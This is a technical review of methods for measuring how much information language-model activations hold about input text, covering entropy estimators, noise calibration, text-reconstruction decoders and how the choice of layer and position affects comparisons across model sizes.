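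The binned estimate tracks how tightly activations cluster. Suppose four equally likely inputs have the activations 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and the intervals are 0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.75 to 1. Each activation falls in a different interval, so the estimate is 2 bits. If training moves the activations to 0.1, 0.11, 0.9 and 0.91, the estimate falls to 1 bit, although all four are still distinct. With intervals of width 0.005, the estimate would have stayed at 2 bits.

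Clustering is still worth measuring because it shows which inputs a network treats as similar, but it doesn't seem to have a simple connection with how well the network generalises. When Goldfeld and colleagues constrained the weights of the tanh network, the clustering largely disappeared and test accuracy was 98% instead of 97%. They also constructed examples of clustering without tanh, so tanh isn't the whole explanation for it.

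*Information Bottleneck* (2021) calculated the mutual information exactly, without choosing any intervals, by using small low-precision networks, whose activations have only finitely many values. This works because an activation vector with few components and few values per component can't always separate the inputs. A language model's activation vector with 4,096 components of 8 bits each can hold 32,768 bits, so low precision alone would probably not make activations for different inputs coincide often enough to matter.

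### Soft entropy and its temperature

Conklin and colleagues calculate soft entropy by comparing an activation's direction with 100 random reference points. This measure also reflects how clustered the activations are, so it can fall throughout a language model's training even while different texts still produce different activations. They argue that estimates on the same sample of text are useful for comparing models, though they don't claim to measure the true entropy of a model's activations.

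Before rescaling and averaging over layers, soft entropy's token information is exactly the mutual information between the token and a coarse reading of the activation. The reading is a single reference point, drawn at random with the softmax weights as the probabilities. By the data processing inequality, this mutual information can't exceed that between the token and the activation itself. The temperature controls how noisy the reading is, and two models can be compared fairly only if the reading is equally noisy for both in some relevant sense.

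Conklin and colleagues lower the temperature for wider models to keep the readings comparable. In their theory, each activation spreads out into a smooth bump on the sphere. They set the temperature so that the bump's KL divergence from an even spread equals the logarithm of 100, the largest value that 100 reference points can register. Their approximate formula gives temperatures of about 0.0073 for OLMo2 1B, 0.0051 for the 7B model and 0.0046 for the 32B model, whose widths are 2,048, 4,096 and 5,120. (They use more exact bounds in practice.)

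For example, suppose someone added zeros to the 1B model's activations until they had 5,120 components. The angles between activations and the information in them would stay the same. Cosine similarities with random reference points would shrink, but the lower temperature would compensate, so the softmax inputs would still typically vary by about 3 and the estimate would stay about the same. At the 1B model's own temperature, the softmax inputs would vary by only about 1.9, so the softmax would be flatter and the token information would normally look smaller.

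An uncorrected temperature would therefore have made larger models appear to hold less information about single tokens, which is also what Conklin and colleagues found. Their calibration removes this artefact, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between the OLMo2 models. The temperature also cannot have caused the fall in token information during the larger models' training, because it is the same for all saved copies of a model.

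The size comparison could still depend on how coarse the estimate is. If a larger model distinguished tokens by smaller angles than a small model does, a coarse estimate would miss many distinctions that a finer one would detect. Conklin and colleagues didn't test this. By their formula, their check with 50 reference points would have raised the temperature by only about 8%. Repeating the analysis of all three models at several temperatures, including much lower ones, would show whether the 1B model has the most token information at every one. This might require more than 100 reference points, because at very low temperatures the number of points limits how much detail the estimate can capture.

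### Adding noise of a known size

Another solution is to add a stated amount of random noise to the activations, so that the mutual information is no longer fixed at the entropy of the input. With Gaussian noise, the mutual information roughly reflects how many groups of activations remain distinguishable.

Goldfeld and colleagues added noise inside their networks during both training and measurement, so the noise was part of how the networks worked. The digit network made about 50 errors without noise and 51 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, but errors rose to 86 at 0.2 and 2,200 at 0.5.

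The amount of noise can even change the direction of a trend. In their simplest example, a single tanh unit learns to separate the input 3 from the inputs −3, −1 and 1. Its weight starts at zero, so all four inputs produce the same output. As the weight grows, the outputs move apart, and then the three that belong to the same class come together again near −1. With little noise, all four outputs become distinguishable, so the mutual information rises, then falls when the three merge. With more noise, the three are never distinguishable, so the mutual information rises as the two classes separate and doesn't fall. The same training run would therefore show compression at the lower noise level but not at the higher one, and both results would be correct for their level of noise.

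Comparisons between models of different sizes also depend on how a researcher scales the noise. Suppose each model receives one of two equally likely inputs. The small model's two activation vectors each have a length of 10 and are 1 apart, and the large model's each have a length of 100 and are 5 apart. The table shows the mutual information with two kinds of Gaussian noise.

| Noise in each direction (standard deviation) | Small model | Large model |
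|---|---|---|
| 1 for both models | 0.16 bits | 0.98 bits |
| 5% of the activation's length | 0.49 bits | 0.16 bits |

The large model's two activations are further apart, so it has the higher mutual information estimate when the same amount of noise is added to both models. If the noise is instead scaled to the length of the activations, the small model has the higher estimate, because its activations are further apart relative to their length.

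Relative noise is usually the better choice because the scale of a model's activations is largely arbitrary. Most transformers normalise the residual stream before passing it to each component, so an activation ten times as long does not by itself give later layers a clearer signal. Floating-point rounding errors also grow with the numbers being rounded. Fixed noise would make sense if a company added the same amount of noise to the activations of all its models to protect its users, though even then it would probably adjust the amount for each model.

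When widths differ, a researcher can set noise relative to the activation's length in two ways, by fixing either the noise's total length or its size in each direction as a share of the activation's length. If the noise is as long as the activation in total, the activation can carry at most half a bit per component, which is 512 bits at a width of 1,024 and 4,096 bits at 8,192. If the noise in each direction is about a third of the activation's length, the limit is about 6.6 bits at both widths. Conklin and colleagues use a calibration that roughly corresponds to fixing the noise per direction. Both choices are valid, but fixing the total length gives wider models more room to show extra information, while fixing the noise per direction removes nearly all of that advantage in advance.

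Noise makes mutual information meaningful, but it is still hard to estimate for all possible inputs. For the tanh network, whose widest hidden layer had ten components, Goldfeld and colleagues' theory required 4 billion samples to keep the error below about 0.8 nats. They used 4 million after checking that the estimates had stabilised. They also prove that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so nobody could collect enough samples to get the same guarantee for a width of 4,096.

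A more modest measurement uses a fixed collection of texts. If a researcher treats 10,000 texts as the entire source and adds Gaussian noise to the recorded activations, the noisy activations follow a known distribution, a mixture of 10,000 Gaussians. Simulation can then accurately estimate the mutual information between the noisy activations and the choice of text, whatever the model's width. The result can't exceed 13.3 bits, and all models would reach that limit if the noise were very small. But the researcher could increase the noise until each model's value dropped to, say, 7 bits, and compare how much noise each model required. Texts that differ only in an early word would make a harder test than unrelated ones. If one model had higher mutual information at low noise and another had higher mutual information at high noise, the first would carry more information in fine detail and the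 second more in broad differences, so no single number could rank them.

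## How the answer depends on the layer and the token position

Every measurement of information, with a decoder or an estimator, also depends on which layer and token positions the activations come from. Badger used the last-token state in the final layer, SIPIT uses all positions of one layer, and Conklin and colleagues averaged over layers. Larger models usually have more layers, so anyone comparing sizes must decide which layer of the small model corresponds to which layer of the large one.

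### One position and all positions together

The activations at all positions of a layer, taken together, can't carry more information about the text than the previous layer's activations, by the data processing inequality. A single position can still gain information through attention.

Suppose every three-word text consists of "Anna" or "Ben", then "phoned" or "emailed", then "Carl" or "Dora". All eight combinations are equally common, so the text has an entropy of 3 bits. In each of the first two layers, every position copies what the position to its left held. The third layer keeps only what helps predict the next word, which after the full text is always "herself" for Anna and "himself" for Ben. The table shows how many bits of information about the text the activations carry.

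| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | All positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Layer 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Layer 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Positions 1 and 2 hold no information about the input at the final layer because the word that follows each of them is random, with two equally likely options. A researcher who studies only the last token would correctly find that its information rises from 1 bit to 3 and then falls back to 1, while one who studies all positions would correctly find no change until the final layer.

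In a model that meets the conditions of the injectivity theorem, the exact activations would always keep those 2 bits, so any such fall must be in what a noisy or limited reader can recover. The data processing inequality doesn't apply to this recoverable information. A later layer can enlarge a difference that was too small to read in an earlier one, so it can rise with depth even when all positions are read together.

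*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* found that the estimated entropy of activations rises with depth at a fixed token position. It also takes more tokens to level off in deeper layers, which may mean that those layers draw on a longer stretch of text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* used activations from all positions and recovered nearly all short prompts even from the last layer of GPT-2 Small.

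### Reading each token at its own position

Wang and colleagues trained a linear decoder for each of seven models and tested it on three types of text, with 200 texts of each type. The table gives the token F1 score for each type. For the news texts, it also gives BLEU-4, which is based on matching runs of up to four tokens.

| Model | Parameters | News, F1 | Film reviews, F1 | ChatGPT answers, F1 | News, BLEU-4 |
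|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| OPT | 2.7 billion | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Falcon | 7 billion | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

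DistilBERT and RoBERTa-large are encoder-only models, the type that BERT belongs to. They have the highest F1 scores although Llama 2 is about 100 times as large as DistilBERT. (DistilBERT's low BLEU score may come from its common version converting text to lower case, which BLEU can count as errors.)

Wang and colleagues describe the task as recovering a sentence from its embedding, but their decoder maps one vector to one score for each vocabulary item. Given a single vector for the whole sentence, it would predict the same token at every position. The high recovery scores are possible only if the decoder reads each token from the activation at that token's own position. This is far easier than recovering a passage from one vector, as Badger's decoders had to do, because the residual stream at each position starts as the embedding of the token there. The decoder only has to identify that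 token after the layers have added their outputs.

The task also favours encoder-only models. They are trained to predict the token at a position from the final activation at that position, whereas decoder-only models are trained to predict the next token. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the encoders' bidirectional attention, but the difference in training objective alone could produce it.

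The layer-by-layer results for two of the models fit this explanation. In RoBERTa-large, recovery declines gradually from the first layer to the last. In OPT, it rises sharply, peaks in the middle layers and then falls, a decline that Wang and colleagues call forgetting. The early rise can't come from new information about the token, so the token must become easier for a linear decoder to read. The later fall may likewise mean only that the token becomes harder for the decoder to read.

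Comparing these seven models can't isolate the effect of size, because no two differ only in size. OPT and GPT-Neo have the same number of parameters and the same width, yet their F1 scores on news differ by 0.05. OPT also scores higher on news than all three 7-billion-parameter models. Training data, vocabulary and design evidently matter enough to hide any moderate effect of size, so the results don't show whether small models preserve more or less information.

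Wang and colleagues also report that recovery is much worse on reviews of 800 to 1,500 tokens, but this is probably weak evidence about activations. RoBERTa-large and DistilBERT accept at most 512 tokens, so no decoder could recover the rest of such a review from them. BLEU also penalizes short outputs, multiplying the score by 0.37 when only the first half of a text is recovered. RoBERTa-large's BLEU-1 score fell by almost exactly that factor, from 0.75 on reviews of 300 to 800 tokens to 0.27 on the longest ones. Scores for the decoder-only models fell similarly, perhaps because the researchers cut the texts to the same length for all models.

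### Reading a passage from one position at different depths

In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) tried the harder task of recovering a passage from a single last-token state, and repeated it at several depths. They trained an adapter, a small network that turns the state into 16 vectors. A separate language model, with its weights frozen, receives these vectors in place of word embeddings and writes out the passage. They trained each adapter on 640,000 16-token Wikipedia passages. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores on 1,000 new passages, which measure how many words the original and recovered passages share, in any order. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the text in every case.

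| Depth | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 15% | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| about 32% | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| about 47% | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| about 63% | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| about 78% | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| about 93% | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

The two Llama models come closest to a comparison of size alone. The larger one scores higher at all six depths, by 0.01 to 0.03. This is weak evidence that larger models' last-token states hold slightly more readable text. Scores vary by about 0.22 between passages, so each average is uncertain by about 0.007, and each adapter comes from a single training run. The larger model's adapter also has about a fifth more weights, because an adapter's size depends on the width of the state. Zhao and colleagues found that enlarging the adapter's hidden layer raised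 ROUGE-1 slightly, so the extra weights might account for part of the lead.

The differences between model families are much larger. Mistral scores up to 0.09 higher than Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same width and number of layers. The choice of layer can also reverse a ranking. At 63% of the depth, Mistral scores 0.53 and Gemma 0.50, but near the output Mistral scores 0.47 and Gemma 0.64. Rankings also depend on which score is used. At its best layer, Gemma has the highest word overlap of the four models, but its reconstructions preserve names and topics less well than those from Mistral's best layer.

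Using a larger language model to write out the text didn't improve the score. From the same layer of Mistral, it was 0.52 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.51 with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Doubling the adapters' training set from 320,000 to 640,000 passages did raise token F1, from 0.477 to 0.505, so the adapters had room to improve and the scores are a minimum for what a decoder could recover.

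A control shows that the adapters use the activations. When Zhao and colleagues paired each activation with an unrelated passage during training, token F1 fell from 0.477 to 0.091.

In both Llama models, the middle layers give better reconstructions than the layers near the output, so Badger's results, which came only from the final layer, may understate what Llama's last-token states contain. But long passages can't be recovered even from the middle layers. At layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-1 fell from 0.62 for 8 tokens to 0.36 for 64. For the 3-billion-parameter model, it was 0.30 at both 128 and 256 tokens, and long passages of English can share that many words by chance. A stricter score that counts pairs of neighbouring words was only 0.07 at 256 tokens, although the reconstructions often still had the right topic.

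No study seems to have decoded inputs from the middle layers of three or more model sizes in the same family. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) instead searched for inputs that reproduce a model's output scores. In models with 33 million to 3 billion parameters, input length and vocabulary size affected the difficulty of the search more than parameter count did.

### How widely the token vectors spread

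Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, compared sizes within one family at every layer, but with a measure that doesn't involve recovering the input. Prompt entropy describes how widely the activations of a single prompt spread over different directions. It starts from the matrix of dot products between the activations at all positions. The eigenvalues λ_i of this matrix show how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. With p_i as each eigenvalue's share of the total, prompt entropy in its usual form is

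$$S = -\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

Four perpendicular vectors of equal length have a prompt entropy of 2 bits, and four identical vectors have a prompt entropy of 0.

In Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, prompt entropy dips in the middle layers, and the dip is deeper in the larger models. Skean and colleagues interpret the deeper dip as stronger compression, with larger models filtering out irrelevant detail better. If they are right, this would support the view that larger models discard more information about their inputs.

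But prompt entropy can fall while the activations gain information. Suppose four tokens have perpendicular vectors of length 1. Attention then records the topic of the passage by adding another perpendicular vector, of length 2, to all four. Each activation now encodes both its token and the topic, but prompt entropy drops from 2 bits to 0.85. A deeper dip in larger models could therefore mean that they share more context between positions, which would agree with Conklin's finding that context takes up a greater proportion of their activations.

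A single unusually long vector can have the same effect. If a prompt's 100 tokens have perpendicular vectors of length 1, lengthening one of them to 100 lowers prompt entropy from 6.6 bits to 0.14. Language models often produce such a long vector for the first token of a text. Skean and colleagues found that the dip appears mainly after the residual connections, where long vectors would build up, but this doesn't show that long vectors cause it.

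Width is unlikely to explain the deeper dip. Prompt entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the width or of the number of tokens, whichever is smaller, so increasing the width can raise this limit but can't lower it. Training also affects prompt entropy, which was higher in a version of Qwen 2.5 with further training on mathematics and step-by-step reasoning than in the original.

Skean and colleagues also apply the formula to the average activations of many prompts and call the result dataset entropy. It can be lower than the mutual information, although they present it as an upper limit. For example, if the average activations of four equally likely prompts point in the same direction and have lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4, dataset entropy is zero, even though the activations identify the prompt and so carry 2 bits of information about it.

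### Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension, an older measure, is the number of independent directions in which activations vary across texts. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues estimated it in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) from the distances between last-token activations. If the activations fill a d-dimensional region evenly, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows in proportion to r^d, so an activation's 20th-nearest neighbour is about 2^(1/d) times as far away as its 10th. A ratio of 1.41 indicates two dimensions, and 1.035 indicates 20.

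Cheng and colleagues studied five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, all with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. On 20-word sequences, the intrinsic dimension was on the order of ten. It peaked between about layer 7 and layer 20 in four of the models, and between layers 17 and 23 in OPT. Around the peak, small neural networks trained on the activations became less accurate at predicting a sentence's length and which words it contained, but were most accurate at detecting scrambled word order and implausible content. Their accuracy at identifying the words partly recovered in later layers. The activations came from the last token, so attention could have brought the information about words back from other positions, or the later layers could have made it easier to decode.

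Intrinsic dimension doesn't measure mutual information. A thousand distinct points identify a thousand inputs equally well whether they lie along a line or fill 20 dimensions. Cheng and colleagues found evidence of this difference in real models when they shuffled the words of texts as a control. Shuffling raises a text's entropy because it makes the next word harder to predict. If the models are injective, their activations carry more information about shuffled text than about ordinary text, yet the intrinsic dimension in the middle layers was lower for shuffled text.

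The study provides little evidence about the effect of size because its five models are so similar in size. The same peak did appear in both a smaller and a larger Pythia model, so it isn't confined to one range of sizes. Models that predicted text better tended to reach the peak at an earlier layer (the correlation between prediction error and the layer where the peak began was 0.65), but this comes from only 15 combinations of model and text collection.

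### Which layers to compare

Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters have 6, 12 and 24 layers, respectively. Layer 6 is therefore the last layer of the smallest model, halfway through the next, and a quarter of the way through the largest. Comparing models at the same relative depth avoids this mismatch. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses the middle layer of each model, which is layer 3, 6 or 12, for most of its experiments. In *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), Skean and colleagues likewise plot depth as a percentage. Models can also be compared at the layer where each scores best.

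The choice of layer and token position can reverse which model appears to encode more information about its input. The table gives invented values for how many bits a decoder can recover from the last-token states of two models.

| Depth | Small model, 12 layers | Large model, 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20 bits (layer 3) | 16 bits (layer 6) |
| 50% | 30 bits (layer 6) | 34 bits (layer 12) |
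| 75% | 24 bits (layer 9) | 22 bits (layer 18) |
| 100% | 12 bits (layer 12) | 10 bits (layer 24) |

At layer 6 the small model leads by 30 bits to 16, but at layer 12 the large model leads by 34 to 12. When the models are compared at equal fractions of their depth, the large model leads at the midpoint and the small model leads at the other three depths. At their best layers, the large model leads by 34 bits to 30. By contrast, the larger of Zhao and colleagues' two Llama models scores higher by all three methods, including at layer 10, where it leads by 0.48 to 0.45.

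Some evidence favours comparing models within a family at the same fraction of their depth. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) tested models with up to 14 billion parameters on a reasoning task about family relationships and tracked when words for relatives became readable in the last-token state. They became readable after about two-thirds of the layers. The exact depth differed between model families but was consistent within each one. However, the study tracked how an answer emerges, and information about the input might change differently across layers.

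When comparing models of different depths, it might be sensible to match first layers with first layers, last with last, and the rest by their fraction of the total depth. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) measured the angle by which each layer turns an activation. The first and last layers turn it by a large angle that is similar in shallow and deep models. In the layers between, the average angle shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers.

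Comparing models at their best layers slightly favors deeper models, because they have more chances to score well by luck. Suppose two models are equally readable at every layer, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of 24 layers would then score about 0.007 higher on average than the best of 6. That gap is a noticeable part of the differences between the two Llama models. Choosing the layer on one set of texts and measuring it on another removes this advantage.

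Some practical questions determine which layer to compare. If a phone runs the first four layers of a model and sends the result to a server, an eavesdropper sees the layer 4 activations, however deep the model is. The privacy risks of a small and a large model should then be compared at layer 4, even if that is a third of the way through the small model and a tenth of the way through the large one.
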